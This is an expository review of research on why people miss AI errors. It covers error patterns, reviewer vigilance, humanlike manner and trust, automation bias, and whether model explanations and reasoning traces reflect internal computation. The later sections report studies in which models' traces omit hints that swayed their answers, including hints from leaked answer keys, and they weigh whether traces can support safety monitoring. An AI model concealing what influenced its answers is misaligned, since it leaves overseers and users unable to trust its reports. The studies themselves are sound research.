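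These models were generally more likely to reject the same false statements when asked directly whether they were true, so their failure to object earlier was not simply a failure to recognise the errors. A user who wants to check an assumption is therefore better off asking about it separately than relying on the model to object during another task.

### Checks designed for human mistakes

Societies have long had ways to catch human errors. Hospitals count surgical instruments so that none are left inside a patient, casinos rotate dealers before they tire, and accountants enter every transaction twice. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that such methods work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, to make several on the same topic, and to make more when they are tired.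 Someone who keeps getting calculus wrong will probably also admit to not knowing much calculus.

According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes occur at seemingly random times, do not cluster around topics, and come with as much confidence as correct answers. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. This would make its work harder to check. An auditor who finds that a clerk has entered one foreign payment incorrectly can look at the other foreign payments and will probably find more mistakes. If the mistakes were scattered at random, finding one would not help locate the others, and the auditor would have to check everything.

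Schneier and Sanders recommend some checks that would exhaust a human worker's patience, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. They also list ways models err like people. For example, the wording of a question affects models' answers, as it affects people's answers in opinion polls, and models guess familiar place names much as people rely on whatever comes to mind first.

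The claim that the mistakes are random is too strong, even for older models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder. On the school problems described earlier, by contrast, ChatGPT 3.5 failed about equally often whether people found them easy or hard. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, with sums that ran from single digits to 100-digit numbers.

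*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that newer models scored almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions. Their remaining mistakes were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned science that is still changing, which are also where a human examiner would look for mistakes. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. Rephrasing a question catches mistakes that vary between attempts, but it is little help against a mistake that a model makes every time, and asking another company's model may not help either.

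The evidence better supports Schneier and Sanders's claim about erratic failures. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which the models were completely reliable. A model might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right. In early 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that almost every leading model still made some mistakes on almost every set of simple tasks. Later models are more consistent, but not entirely so. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that GPT-5 followed 96 per cent of instructions about the number of words to write in an ordinary test, but scored 88 per cent on a stricter measure of consistency. A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83 to 40 per cent.

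Some erratic failures are easy to notice. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a task in medical education. Several gave flawless results whenever they completed the task but failed to complete it on another run. A missing result won't mislead anyone the way a plausible wrong answer can.

The evidence also supports the argument about confidence fairly well. Zhou and colleagues sorted the models' replies into correct answers, wrong answers and replies that avoided the question. Early models often produced text that users could hardly mistake for an answer. Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers but also replaced many of the evasions with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models generally did not decline more often as questions got harder, whereas a person would. The study covered only models from 2023 or earlier,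 and none that use tools or write long reasoning traces, so newer models may admit ignorance more often.

### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants accepted many wrong answers, except on easy sums and many of the anagrams. They did not reject answers more often as the questions got harder, even though people can recognise a hard question. Anyone can check a solution to an anagram by comparing its letters with the originals, however confident the model sounds. The prose matters much less when a task has a test like this, and it doesn't affect software that checks mathematical proofs.

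The researchers report people's judgments by the difficulty of the question, not by the model that answered it. The survey therefore does not establish that people catch fewer errors as models improve, though it is sometimes taken to mean that. The researchers do argue, plausibly but without testing it in the paper, that rarer errors will surprise users more. Nobody relied on early models to add 20 and 183, because they failed so often. Once a model can add 50-digit numbers, people start using it as a calculator and are surprised when it fails on a simple sum.

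Each remaining error can be expected to be harder to catch. If the last mistakes fall on the hardest questions, as in medical genetics, fewer reviewers will know enough to recognise them. Reviewers may also become less watchful when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading is different from searching images, but a reviewer who has approved 99 good answers in a row may well read the hundredth less carefully.

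Mistakes can be harder to catch and still do less harm overall if the model makes far fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and a reviewer misses a tenth of them, so 20 get through. A new model gets 10 wrong and the reviewer misses half, so 5 get through. The reviewer has become much worse at catching mistakes, but users are better off. They would be worse off only if the new model's success led people to give it work in which a single mistake does far more harm.

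A reviewer of a very accurate model also raises false alarms. If the reviewer doubts 2 per cent of the new model's 990 correct answers, that makes about 20 false alarms, against 5 real errors caught. Standard tests of AI have had a similar problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* re-examined the answers that tests had marked as wrong and found that, for most of the tests, the majority of these "errors" came from bad questions or faulty answer keys. A reviewer who keeps finding that the model was right may reasonably start to distrust their own doubts, including the justified ones.

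How people use a model affects which failures they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, use "fluency" to mean a user's skill with AI, not the quality of a text. They analysed about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 and used other language models to rate the users' skill and identify failures. Failures occurred in 64 per cent of the most skilled users' conversations and 24 per cent of the least skilled users'. But 59 per cent of the most skilled users' failures were visible in the conversation, usually because the user objected or asked for a correction. For the least skilled users the figure was 12 per cent, and they more often accepted a reply that had missed the point.

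Skilled users attempted harder tasks, which may explain why they ran into more failures. The raters also judged skill partly by whether a user questioned the model's output, so the method itself partly creates the link between skill and visible failures. Still, the pattern suggests that users who never see a mistake should not conclude that there are none, since a conversation will seem to go perfectly if they accept every answer.

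### Fluency without a human manner

Readers may believe a false encyclopedia entry because it is fluent, well organised and confident, even though an encyclopedia doesn't seem like a person. If chat assistants persuade people in the same way, their resemblance to people would not be the main reason people miss the assistants' errors.

Several of the experiments support this explanation. Reber and Schwarz changed only the colour of the letters. Martindale and Carpuat used translation software that addressed nobody and had no personality. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues identified ChatGPT's answer 81 per cent of the time, often by its formal style, yet they missed many of its errors, so recognising that a machine had written it evidently did not protect them. Only two of the twelve programmers mentioned ChatGPT's ability to imitate human answers as a reason for trusting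 it.

But the two effects may be linked. Potts and Sudhof suggest that because AI systems use language so fluently, people assume they will follow a conversation as a person does, keeping track of what both sides know. A user who assumes this may leave out details that a colleague would already know, and fail to notice that the answer rests on a wrong guess about those details. In that case, fluency hides the mistake by making the system seem human, even if the user would say that it is a machine.

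None of these studies separated the effect of fluent prose from that of a humanlike manner. Researchers could do so by writing the same wrong answer in four versions, fluent and clumsy, each with and without the humanlike manner. If readers missed the error more often in the fluent versions and manner made no difference, the prose would be the cause. If they missed it more often in the humanlike versions, however good the prose, manner would matter too. If prose were the main problem, a colder personality would do little to help people find an assistant's mistakes, but wording that matched the model's real confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues tried, should help whether or not the assistant seemed human.

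## Whether a humanlike manner makes people trust a system more

One assistant might report "Rain is likely tomorrow" and another "I'm sorry to say it'll probably rain tomorrow!" The forecasts are equally fluent and accurate, and differ only in manner, which includes features such as first-person speech, warmth, empathy, a voice and a name. An experiment on manner has to keep the content of the answers the same, because changing a model's manner can also change its accuracy. The warmth training mentioned earlier led to more wrong answers.

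### Why people respond to manner

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers as social actors. In one experiment from this line of research, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, yet they denied being polite to a machine. Akbulut and colleagues recount that participants in such studies also applied gender stereotypes to computers they knew were not human. Later researchers dispute that people follow the same social script with every machine, and think people are more sociable with machines that give more human cues.

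The three-factor theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) attributes anthropomorphism to ready knowledge about people, the wish to understand and the wish for company. Unlike Reeves and Nass's account, it predicts who will anthropomorphise most. In one experiment cited by Akbulut and colleagues, people whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely human-shaped robots as more humanlike.

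Neither theory implies that people will believe what a humanlike machine tells them, since people often doubt what other people tell them. A humanlike manner might make users more polite or more willing to confide without making them less likely to check an answer.

In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes an evolutionary hypothesis. For most of human history, only living creatures with bodies to look after could communicate fluently and respond to what someone had just said. The human brain therefore takes these signals as evidence of a mind, and chat models now produce them without a body. Macrine predicts that people will respond to the signals whatever they believe about the system, so even users who know it isn't a person will keep responding as if it were one. If so, redesigning assistants should change these responses more than educating users would.

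### Experiments on voice, warmth and empathy

Some of the evidence that a humanlike manner increases trust comes from studies of cars and robots. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which Waytz and colleagues gave a self-driving car humanlike features and found that people trusted it more. It also cites a robot study in which anthropomorphism was among the best predictors of trust and compliance.

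*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of a voice and the word "I" on 2,165 American adults. Participants asked what looked like a language model 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, except that some began with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found". In half of the experiment's versions, a synthetic voice also read the answer aloud.

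People who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. But the voice had no significant overall effect on how trustworthy they considered the system, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The word "I" had no general effect on any of these ratings, though it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate.

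Participants who saw the system as more humanlike also tended to rate it more trustworthy, even though neither the voice nor the word "I" raised trustworthiness ratings on average. Surveys often find the same correlation, but it need not mean that a humanlike manner causes trust. Someone who likes new technology may give high ratings on both questions. The voice may also have made answers seem more accurate for a reason other than sounding humanlike, such as holding people's attention.

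*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 Americans from four generations, using the same voice and wording. According to a Google Research summary, the voice again increased perceived accuracy, with no sign that its effect differed between generations. The two papers share researchers, a design and perhaps some participants, so they may not be independent confirmations.

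*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published by KU News in October 2026, describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 people who used voice assistants. Users who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The link between humanlikeness and perceived risk ran mainly through enjoyment. The survey can't establish that humanlike design causes the lack of concern, although the headline suggests it does. People who worry little about security may find it easier to enjoy the assistant. Concern about security, such as who can hear a recording, is also different from doubt about whether an answer is correct.

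Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Participants rated each combination on seven-point scales.

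| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in perceived humanlikeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence increased trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Participants rated the warmest version 2.8 points warmer than the coldest, and the most competent version 3.0 points more competent than the least. They noticed both changes about equally, so overly subtle instructions don't explain why warmth had less effect on trust. Warmth also made the chatbot seem 0.4 points more competent, which may explain part of its effect on trust. People trusted a very warm chatbot no more than a moderately warm one, so warmth affected trust mainly because people trusted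 a cold chatbot less.

Trusting an assistant can mean believing in its ability, its integrity or its goodwill. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, asked 270 American Reddit users about all three. Among people who considered the assistant equally intelligent, those who found it more humanlike credited it with more goodwill, but not reliably with more ability or integrity. This is a correlation, but it fits Kadambi and colleagues' results. Goodwill is a poor guide to ability, which is what someone needs to judge when deciding whether to check a figure.

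Most of these experiments used short exchanges, and a model may behave differently as a conversation continues. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. A simulated user held 960 conversations with each model, and each conversation contained five replies from the model. A model that had just behaved in a humanlike way was more likely to do so again in its next reply. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply. This finding is less informative, because an even spread across the five replies would put 80 per cent of first appearances there.

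Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They rated the version that often behaved in these ways 4.0 out of 5 for humanlikeness, and the version that rarely did 3.25. The researchers did not measure trust, so it is still unknown whether trust builds up over a long conversation.

### What people have heard about the system

The way an AI system is described can change people's impressions of it, even when the system stays the same. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, gave 310 people one of three descriptions of a mental-health chatbot: that it cared about them, that it meant to manipulate them, or that it had no motives. Those who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Fewer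 than half of those told it was manipulative believed the description.

This seems to contradict Macrine's prediction, since different beliefs led to different responses, but the conversations also changed. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that people who expected a caring chatbot had increasingly positive conversations, while those who expected manipulation had more negative ones. A chatbot that replies in the user's tone will end up giving these groups different signals. Axios also mentions a word-puzzle study in which people liked the game better when told that AI was adjusting its difficulty, although no AI was involved, so a flattering description can improve ratings without making a system seem human.

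Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, avoided the problem of changing conversations by showing people videos instead of having them talk to a model. In November 2024 they assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three short videos or none. One video explained how language models work as machines, another described which tasks they suit as tools, and a third presented them as possible companions. Viewers of the companion video credited language models with more mental abilities than the other groups did, and rated them as more humanlike (2.62 out of 7, compared with 2.15). But they trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31, compared with 4.77).

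The machine video did not reduce the mental abilities people attributed to language models. This fits the Macrine hypothesis that explanations do little. But the ratings were already low without a video, so they had little room to fall.

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues described earlier, humanlike wording had little effect on readers' opinions of AI. Their statistical method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence for an effect. The results favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 opinions they measured and were inconclusive for the other. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Inie and colleagues in which humanlike descriptions did not affect trust in AI systems. Chen and colleagues' videos may have had more effect because they differed in information as well as wording.

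### Experiments that measured what people did

The studies of manner and description above measured trust by asking people about it, and their answers can be a poor guide to how they behave. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a study of everyday moral dilemmas, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both.

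*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to measure behaviour. In each of six countries, 400 people chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday topics such as food. Everyone knew it was an AI. The most humanlike version had a person's name, used emojis and informal language, varied its speed and showed empathy. The least humanlike had a robot icon, replied at a steady speed and kept mainly to facts. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real rewards, where they gained by handing over points only if the AI returned enough of them.

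The most humanlike version scored 0.39 higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale, and people sent it more messages, but they entrusted it with almost exactly the same number of points. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference in trust of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally considered a small effect. People did not rate the more humanlike version as significantly more intelligent or competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this may be why people did not trust it more.

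The average effect may not hold in every country. Participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the version designed to be most humanlike significantly more humanlike, but those in Egypt, India and Japan did not. Humanlike designs increased reported trust among Brazilian participants, while one such design reduced it among Japanese participants. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

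The points game tests whether people expect the AI to treat them fairly. Someone could expect fairness and still doubt its account of a medicine's side effects. Even the plain version held a fluent conversation, and if Reeves and Nass are right, that may be enough to make people respond socially. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not. Participants most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether it understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. A company could remove an assistant's name and emojis and leave most of those features in place. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra friendliness adds little trust of this kind, but it can't measure how much trust conversation itself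 adds.

Dreyfuss and Raux did find that people relied more on a humanlike AI. In their experiment with blue and green maths problems, more people gave every problem to the humanlike AI than to the "black box". That choice depended on the AI's ability, which makes it closer to ordinary oversight than the points game is. But the experiment was small and needs repeating with a current chat model.

Chen and colleagues also measured reliance. In August 2025, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was completely banned. The machine video made people less likely to go along with contradictory answers. A reminder of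 how the system works may therefore help people notice faults that are visible in the answer itself, but not necessarily a false statement in a consistent answer.

In the quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people could change their answers after seeing a language model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice, those who thought it more conscious were not, and those who attributed more feelings to it took less advice. These are again correlations, but they are based on people's decisions and agree with the finding that competence matters much more than warmth.

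### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People relied too much on machines long before machines could chat. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that usually signalled when to act. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time. The aid had no personality, and the students could see the gauges themselves. Their error was one form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In the other form, people follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

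People can also abandon a machine too readily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people choose whether to base their bonus on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. It may happen because people expect a machine to be nearly perfect and take a mistake as proof that it doesn't work, whereas they expect a person to make mistakes and learn from them.

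Before people see a system make mistakes, they can even trust it more because it seems mechanical. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The greater trust that Chen and colleagues found after the tool video may be a similar effect. So a user who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may be trusting the chatbot as they would a calculator.

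Humanlikeness could still explain why people rely more on one of two equally accurate systems, as in the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. It might also affect how people react to mistakes. Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, a humanlike character or a person, and made the advice less reliable over time. Trust in the computer started higher but fell more steeply. If the same is true of chat assistants, a humanlike manner would do little at first but make users more forgiving later, which would help them if the assistant is usually right but harm them if it keeps making mistakes.

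A humanlike manner can also make disappointment worse. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, review evidence that people feel uneasy with a system, or reject it, when it looks more human than its abilities justify. They recommend that designers match the strength of humanlike cues to what the system can do. To test whether a friendly manner makes users of chat assistants more forgiving or more disappointed, researchers could have a warm assistant and a plain one make the same mistakes over several weeks, and record which answers people check afterwards.

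## Whether a model's explanation matches what it computed

A user who doubts an assistant's answer can ask how it got there, as people do with colleagues. With a language model, researchers can sometimes also trace the computation and compare it with the explanation.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million "features", each of which responds to a particular pattern, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features activated which others.

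When the model completes "36+59=", two paths run side by side:

- The approximate path treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a total near 92.
- The last-digit path registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table then indicates that the total ends in 5.

The model combines the two results. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

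Neither path carries a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 9. They traced the computation again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, written mostly by people who had learned to carry at school. It learned to add through adjustments that made correct answers more likely, whatever method produced them.

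The explanation is still a valid argument, since anyone who follows it will get 95. It would be less helpful if the model's answer were wrong. If the approximate path had produced a total near 82, the last digit would still be 5, and the model would answer 85. A teacher would suspect that the model had failed to carry the 1, and another explanation in terms of carrying would not reveal that the error was in the approximate path.

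Some explanations do match what the model computed. In the same study, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the model wrote "pre-eclampsia". When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, so the condition it gave in its explanation had affected its answer. A user who saw only the two explanations could not have told which one was accurate.

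The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the stand-in is an imperfect copy, so they tested the addition features in the real model. In a prompt where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication, replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the year from 1995 to 1998. Other models add in different ways, which also differ from the method people learn at school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers.

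### Reasoning traces and the hints they leave out

A reasoning trace seemed a more promising record than an explanation given after the answer, because the trace comes first and may influence the answer, whereas a later explanation can't. Traces are also in ordinary language, so a supervisor can read them without knowing how to inspect a network, and software can search thousands of them for signs of trouble. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), whose title abbreviates "chain of thought", another name for a trace, estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using traces treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among 42 papers on medical AI, the share was 38 per cent. The paper disputes that traces do this, and Anthropic has likewise asked whether a model's written steps are sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

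Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39 per cent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

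Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a model might answer B at first, then C after reading that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

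| What the hint claimed about the answer | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Acknowledgments of hints were most common in the traces when the hints involved breaking rules. This is somewhat reassuring, because supervisors especially want to know about those cases. Acknowledgments were less common when the hints involved social pressure, which matters to a doctor who mentions a tentative diagnosis to an AI assistant and wants to know whether its agreement is independent.

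DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one, but this does not show that traces became much more faithful. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Grading the same traces a second way raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

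These rates affect how much a supervisor can learn from a trace that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint influences 40 of 100 answers, and no trace mentions a hint that had no influence. If traces acknowledge 70 per cent of the influences, 28 will mention the hint, and 12 of the other 72 answers (17 per cent) were influenced. If traces acknowledge only 25 per cent, 10 will mention the hint, and 30 of the other 90 answers (33 per cent) were influenced. That is not much below the 40 per cent the supervisor could have assumed without reading any traces.

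### Whether a trace is "thinking"

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that people can't take everything in a trace at face value. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked whether traces still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR sees a trace as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or keeping track of many steps, not as a story about the model's reasoning. If so, hints are a hard test for traces, because a model can switch its answer from B to C without writing anything down. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper leaves most of the working there, and traces should similarly reveal more about long, complicated tasks than about simple choices.

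Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to describing traces as thinking at all. Developers typically reward a model for the right final answer, whether or not the trace is valid. Readers then see phrases such as "aha" or "wait a minute", which would suggest a sudden realisation in a person, and assume the rest of the trace is sound too.

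Much of their evidence comes from mazes, because a program can check every step of a solution. They trained models on mazes, the correct routes, and traces of the steps that a standard route-finding method called A* took to find those routes. Whether a model's own trace was valid was only loosely related to whether its route was correct. They then trained other models with each maze's trace swapped for that of a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct and when all of them were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed the two. A model trained on complicated mazes also often produced extremely long traces for spaces with no walls, so the length of a trace is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

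The maze results show that a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that a chat model's traces are equally uninformative, since chat models learned from human writing before they learned to produce traces, and the traces in Young's study usually acknowledged the hint. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but say the correspondence may be accidental and could disappear as developers train more heavily on final answers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also calls it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring if the evidence that they correspond to internal computation is only circumstantial.

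Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which seeing the trace, or a summary of it, made people who could not check a model's answers themselves more likely to accept them, even when they were wrong. So people seem to treat a trace as evidence of how the model worked. Most users of commercial assistants see only summaries, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the full traces. In Young's study, a rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88 per cent of traces but only 29 per cent of final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a model told to select one answer may simply have left out how it chose.

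This disagreement is partly about who reads the trace and why. METR is thinking of developers looking for signs of trouble, while Kambhampati and colleagues are mainly worried about users who read the trace for a reason to trust the answer. A developer learns something useful when a trace mentions a stolen answer key, but the absence of anything suspicious doesn't give a user much reason to trust the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself.

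### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, the addition study's first author, tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. He planted a known concept in a model and checked whether the model reported it. To get a pattern for "bread", for instance, he recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked about bread and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the pattern to its activity while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept from its own words.

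Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective strength and place for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. To check whether the injection just made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey also tried it with unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no". This did not produce more "yes" answers. Even when the model detected and named the concept, it may have made up the other details it gave, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense".

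In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

Researchers have since found similar abilities in open models but disagree about how to interpret them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying its content, and often wrongly guessed a common object such as an apple. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also describes detection as far more reliable than identification.

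Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models were detecting the injection or just something unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic, but did not alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had shown the same pattern as Claude in a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "a manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because people outside Anthropic cannot access those models' internal activity. They conclude that the original test doesn't establish introspection, without ruling out that models can introspect.

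*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is more favourable. It traces detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off a default answer of "no". The base model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one, so the ability to tell the difference came from post-training. But post-training also seems to have hidden some of that ability. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied an injection even though its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting it. A model's denial may therefore partly reflect how developers trained it to talk about itself.

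In these experiments, researchers never asked a model why it had given an ordinary answer. A model that detects a disturbance could give a useful warning but might still be unable to describe how it added two numbers.

### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

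The same article recounts a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that resembles the hint tests. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Everyone who had first seen a useless hint credited that one instead.

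Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, so their explanations are accurate when the real cause happens to be plausible. Claude's explanation that it adds two-digit numbers by carrying the 1 would fit this pattern, since that is the most familiar method.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy mixed, because it is widely cited but no experimental research programme continued its work. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes Nisbett and Wilson's long debate with Anders Ericsson and Herbert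 Simon, who defended verbal reports and trusted what people say while they work on a problem more than what they say afterwards. A model's reasoning traces may have a similar advantage over its later explanations.

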